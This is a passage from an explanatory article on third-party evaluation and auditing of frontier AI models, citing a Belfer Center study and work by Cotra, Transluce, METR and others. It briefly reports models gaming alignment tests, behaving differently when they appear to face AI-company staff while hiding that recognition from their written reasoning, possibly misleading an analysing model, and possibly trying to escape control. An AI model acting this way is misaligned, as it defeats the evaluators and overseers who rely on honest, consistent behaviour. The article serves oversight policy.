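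A testing body shared by several companies would depend less on any one client. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms have to join and fund. No single company could dismiss such a body, though the industry might still press it to lower its standards. A publicly funded institute avoids that pressure, but AISI's position shows that it also needs legal powers.

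### Do findings change decisions?

The best evidence on whether companies act on outside findings comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It extracts 1,120 separate findings from these reports and classes 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

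The researchers set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the findings met them. For each of these, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or restricted access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it to the finding. The researchers found no such response in 154 cases (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

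The 86% includes any flaw that a company fixed quietly, or announced fixing without crediting the evaluator, so the share of findings that companies ignored may be lower. If companies had quietly dealt with half of these 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The study also relies on published reports, so it may miss problems that evaluators reported privately and the company fixed before release. It does show that the public can rarely confirm that a finding led to a repair.

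The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up would make companies respond more consistently. Under American transport law, for example, the transport secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board. A similar rule for AI companies would let them disagree with an evaluator but require them to give their reasons.

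### Can auditors keep up?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may also do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to game them.

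Auditors can already check many useful things, such as whether a kill switch works, whether a training run stopped after a reviewer vetoed it, and whether the published incidents match the internal list. These checks can't establish how likely a catastrophe is. For that judgement, Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that other researchers can examine it, instead of relying on the opinion of a few people with access.

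Evaluation methods also go out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots and asked them questions. An auditor now has to assess agents that work for days and may cooperate with hundreds of others.

Models may also behave differently for an auditor. In August, the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, which makes the change harder to notice.

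Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't let anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors can run staged tests to explore dangers that haven't occurred yet, and also sample real use to check whether the model behaves as it did in the tests.

Finding enough auditors may be difficult. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, and most people with that expertise already work for developers. Automated tools such as Anthropic's automated red team could help. But METR used a language model to analyse the Hugging Face attack and could not rule out that the model had misled it. Automated checks therefore still need some human review.

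### Questions to ask of any published assessment

- Which version of the system does it cover, with which tools, users and safeguards, and is that the version people are using?
- Does it cover misuse, reliability, security, misalignment and systemic effects? If it leaves one out, who else is assessing it?
- How much risk remains, what is the limit, and who set it?
- If the system were dangerous, would these tests probably have revealed it?
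- Which outsiders saw the evidence, who paid them, and could the company change or block what they published?
- Which result would have stopped the release, and has such a result ever stopped one?
- What did the company do about the problems that outsiders found, and can anyone confirm it?
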